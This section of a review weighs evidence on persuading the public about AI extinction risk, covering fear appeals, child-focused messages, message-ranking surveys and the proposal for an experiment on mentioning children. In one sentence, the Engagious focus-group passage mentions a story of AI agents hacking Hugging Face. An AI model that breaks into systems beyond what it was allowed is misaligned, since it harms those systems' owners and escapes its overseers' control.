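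This is more encouraging than the tree-planting result because people gave up money. But it comes from one experiment with a few hundred people, and the much larger international study found no gain on its demanding task. The writing exercise also didn't mention children, so people without children could do it as easily as parents. The exercise may work less well for extinction, because nobody would be left to remember anyone. A campaigner could still ask people what they would like to have done if the world survives.

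A story about a sympathetic child doesn't always change what people support. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on science funding with 1,007 people. One group used an AI system to help them write about their own lives, imagining a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to research training. A second group read about a girl whose cancer went away after a new treatment. A third wrote about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

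People who wrote about themselves supported science funding 0.16 standard deviations more than those who read about the girl, and 0.10 more than those who wrote about an unrelated topic, a celebrity, though the second difference was not statistically significant. The girl's story therefore appears to have raised support no more than writing about a celebrity did. It did make the issue feel about 0.44 standard deviations closer, so readers seem to have been moved by the story without changing their views on funding.

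Personal stories did better in a second experiment, on cyberattacks against satellites, where they raised policy support by 0.54 standard deviations compared with an expert-written story. Most people already have views on science, but few have any on satellite security. The paper suggests that making a danger feel personal persuades people most when they haven't made up their minds, though it is a preprint and neither experiment concerned AI.

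### Whether parents care more

In the British panel study by Thomas and colleagues, new parents became slightly less green in a few habits, and only people who were already very concerned about the environment became slightly keener to live sustainably after their first child. New parents are short of time and sleep, so the change in habits is weak evidence of what they value. But if having a child usually made people care more about the future, as campaigners who address parents generally assume, a study of that size should have found more sign of it.

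Later work from New Zealand is consistent with this. Taciano Milfont and colleagues (2020) used seven years of a national survey to follow the same people before and after they had a child, and found no significant change in their environmental attitudes or behavior.

A Swedish survey by Sara Ekholm and Anna Olofsson (2017) helps explain why campaigners might think otherwise. Parents reported worrying more about climate change than people without children did, but they didn't rate the risk as higher. This suggests that parents may be easier to frighten than other people, though not easier to convince. However, the survey questioned people only once, so it can't show that having children caused the worry.

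All three studies appeared in peer-reviewed journals, but they concern the environment, not AI. A parent who thinks climate change will mostly harm people not yet born may react differently to a warning that AI could kill the child they already have. Nobody has yet followed people through a first birth to see whether they become more concerned about AI.

### Frightening and hopeful articles about AI

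The closest test of Witte's ideas in the context of AI is *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, a master's student at Oxford. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI. One article covered only the risks, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% in the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Readers of the hopeful article were also more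 likely to think regulation would work, and Johanna thinks this partly explains their support for the agency.

That fits Witte's model fairly well, since people seem to have wanted regulation more when they expected it to help. But the study used only one article for each kind of appeal, and readers also found the hopeful article more credible, which could have had the same effect. The dissertation has not been peer reviewed, and Johanna says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

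A frightening text can also reduce people's confidence in the remedy. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about severe risks from AI. Afterward, readers were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and had less faith that testing could make AI safe. Results were inconclusive for their views on whether humans might lose control of AI. A campaign for mandatory safety tests could therefore lose parents' support if its warnings make the tests seem useless. The study is a preprint that compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and it included the group mainly to check that reading could change opinions at all.

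People who know little about AI risk seem the easiest to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after a Harvard book event in March 2026. Among those with little prior knowledge, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered them. The share who wanted the risk to be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, or about three people, because nearly everyone already agreed. The survey had no comparison group, and attendees may have wanted to show that they had learned something.

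The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of existential risk, has run before-and-after studies of news coverage. Georgiadis (2023) studied the American and Dutch public in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*. *AI X-risk in the News* describes a later study in which people rated the risk from 0 to 10 before and after seeing an article or video, and also gave their views on a moratorium. People who answer the same question before and after an alarming video can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. Neither study is peer-reviewed.

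The Existential Risk Observatory has a better measure of awareness. It asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI, so the question doesn't lead them. About 7% of Americans listed AI in early 2023 and 12% a few months later, according to an Observatory researcher who commented on Johanna's post. The Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reported twice that share from a sample of 300, and a later update put it at 34%. With 300 people, the margin of error around 24% is about five points, so the rise from 12% is too large to be chance. But the Observatory recruits through Prolific, a survey site whose participants tend to be liberal and well educated. The figures also don't show which warnings, if any, caused the increase.

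### Children compared with extinction

The Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI, has the most direct evidence that talk of children gets a response. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

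Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, below those about weapons of mass destruction, even though such weapons are among the most likely ways AI might kill everyone. This suggests that people respond more to a danger they can picture than to the word "existential."

The ranking doesn't show that a campaign against extinction would gain by mentioning children. In the focus groups, people kept returning to two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who died by suicide after using chatbots. Children and existential risk were separate themes, so the test compared one danger with another, rather than an extinction warning that mentions a child with one that doesn't. The method also always ranks some message last, even if every message would move people to act or none would.

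The children theme also appealed to people without children, who ranked it second of the six. People over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, though it is hard to separate the effect of having children from the effect of age in this survey. In Seismic's separate five-country survey, 69% of parents worried about a child forming a romantic relationship with an AI, but this worry is about living children's use of technology.

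Extinction also ranked last in a larger British trial. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay on an effective altruism forum, reports that in March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Since the top theme scored exactly 100, these scores are probably relative rather than percentages of people who would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. The trial didn't test a message about children.

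The essay argues that real life confirms this, because PauseAI's largest protest drew about 300 people while a petition against one Pennsylvania data center got more than 1,800 signatures. Marching through London takes much more effort than signing a petition, so the comparison is weak evidence. The essay also says that Seismic found concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, who include Seismic staff, cite the same survey as evidence that it was holding steady at around 60%. Until someone explains the difference, neither figure is a good basis for a campaign.

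*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that the most compelling of several stories about AI was a hypothetical one about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. People generally feel more for one person they can picture than for a large number. This helps explain why a mother might bring a photograph of her daughter to convey a risk to billions of people. But people don't necessarily act on a story they find compelling, and in Seismic's test, vivid storytelling did worse than plain statements of risk.

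These studies predate Coxon's warning in September 2026. The most recent is *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), for which the message-testing firm Engagious had focus groups react to scripts about AI in July and August. In the July script, the reason given for worrying was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

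In August Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like conjecture now seemed plausible. But Engagious changed several parts of the script at once and doesn't report how many people took part, so this is only weak evidence that the hacking story caused the improvement. Engagious recommends mentioning harm to children early, among the problems AI already causes, and discussing catastrophe later.

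Focus group participants in July supported all six proposed safety policies, such as government testing and a "kill switch," whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is typical, campaigners may not need to frighten people to win support for such policies. Fear might still affect how urgent people think the issue is or how they vote, but the focus groups couldn't establish this.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

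*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the objection that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. According to DIZH, a research initiative in Zurich, more than 10,000 Americans and Britons took part. Some saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about present harms such as discrimination, and others about the benefits of AI.

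The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout. This peer-reviewed study is the strongest so far on warnings about AI, and it is good evidence that fear of catastrophe doesn't make voters forget present harms. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes says only that attention to long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments measured concern, which isn't limited in the way that legislators' time is.

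### Whether any test isolates the family

The next table compares the main tests on AI. Of these, only the study by Hoes and Gilardi appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Form of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | More than 10,000 Americans and Britons | Randomly assigned headlines | Journal article |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults | Randomly assigned harms | Summary in a forum essay |
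| Johanna | 1,200 Americans | Three articles and a control group | Master's dissertation |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Choices among 18 messages | Preprint |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 Americans who read the "Doomsday" packet | Same people before and after | Preprint |
| Harvard event | 89 people who attended | Same people before and after | Preprint |
| Engagious | American focus groups of unreported size | Two scripts, weeks apart | Company summary |

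None of these studies compared the same warning about an AI catastrophe with and without a child in it, so nobody knows whether Yudkowsky's mention of a child's lost tooth or Roher's mention of his unborn son persuades anyone the argument alone would not.

A simple experiment could test whether mentioning children makes a warning about AI more persuasive. Researchers could tell all participants that some experts put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%. Half would read that this could kill "everyone," and half that it could kill "everyone, including the children you love." Researchers would also give half of each group an action they could take. They could then count how many people in each group signed a real petition, and ask everyone to recall the probability to see whether those who read about children remembered it as higher than it was.

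If 25% of people normally signed and mentioning children raised this to 30%, a study would need about 2,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Detecting an increase five points larger among parents than among others would take about 10,000 people, half of them parents. A small pilot could easily miss both effects and leave campaigners thinking that mentioning children makes no difference.

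### What carries over from health and climate to AI

Most of the evidence for fear appeals comes from health, where the frightened person can usually do something that works. A parent who fears a car crash, for example, can protect their own child by using a car seat. One household's emissions hardly affect climate change, but its members can at least see their energy use fall. A family can do almost nothing in private to make an AI catastrophe less likely, and canceling a chatbot subscription or moving to the country would not prevent one.

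That leaves political action, where one person's effect on their own child's risk is tiny. Suppose that 100,000 phone calls would raise a bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points, and that the law would lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. (These numbers are invented.) Each call then lowers a daughter's risk by

0.1 × 0.01 ÷ 100,000 = 0.00000001,

or one in 100 million. Spread over eight billion people, that is 80 lives saved on average, which is an excellent return on three minutes. So an appeal to a mother's love for her daughter may get her attention, but the best reason for her to pick up the phone is what the call could do for everyone else's children.

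Campaigners can make calling seem more worthwhile by showing that many others are doing it and that calls have changed votes before, but they should do this only when both claims are true. The research doesn't show any honest way to make a frightened parent feel in control of something she can't control, and a parent who calls five times and sees nothing happen may trust the next campaign less.

The findings on attitudes probably transfer to AI risk better than those on behavior. Short messages can raise people's estimates of AI risk and their support for rules on AI, at least for a few minutes, much as they do for other threats. The climate research gives less reason to expect that such messages will lead people to make sacrifices. Effects may also be smaller after September 2026, because fewer people are hearing the argument for the first time.

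Couples deciding whether to have a child are an exception, because they have a private choice that feels effective. If they never conceive, no child of theirs can die in a catastrophe. Staying childless does nothing to prevent the catastrophe, but Witte's model suggests that frightened people look for something that will protect them, and most couples are able to avoid having a child. The Norwegian experiment found that people who read a gloomy story about the economy planned fewer children. A campaign that tells young adults that AI may kill their children could unintentionally have the same effect, but none of the other studies asked participants about their plans for a family.
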